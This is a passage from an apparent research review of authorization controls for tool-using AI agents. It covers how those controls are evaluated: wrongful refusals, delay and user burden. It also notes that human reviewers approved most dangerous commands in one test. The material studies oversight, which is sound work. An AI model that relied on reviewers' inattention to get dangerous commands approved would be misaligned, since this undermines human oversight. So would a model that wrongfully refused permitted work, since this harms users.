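*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for these controls and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. Of these, the burden on users has been tested least. Jing counted unanswered questions as approvals, Eisenach and colleagues fixed the answers to disputed calls in advance, and Zhu and colleagues simulated their users. Progent's perfect score depended on the assumption that the reviewer stays careful, but Anthropic's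 paid testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven.
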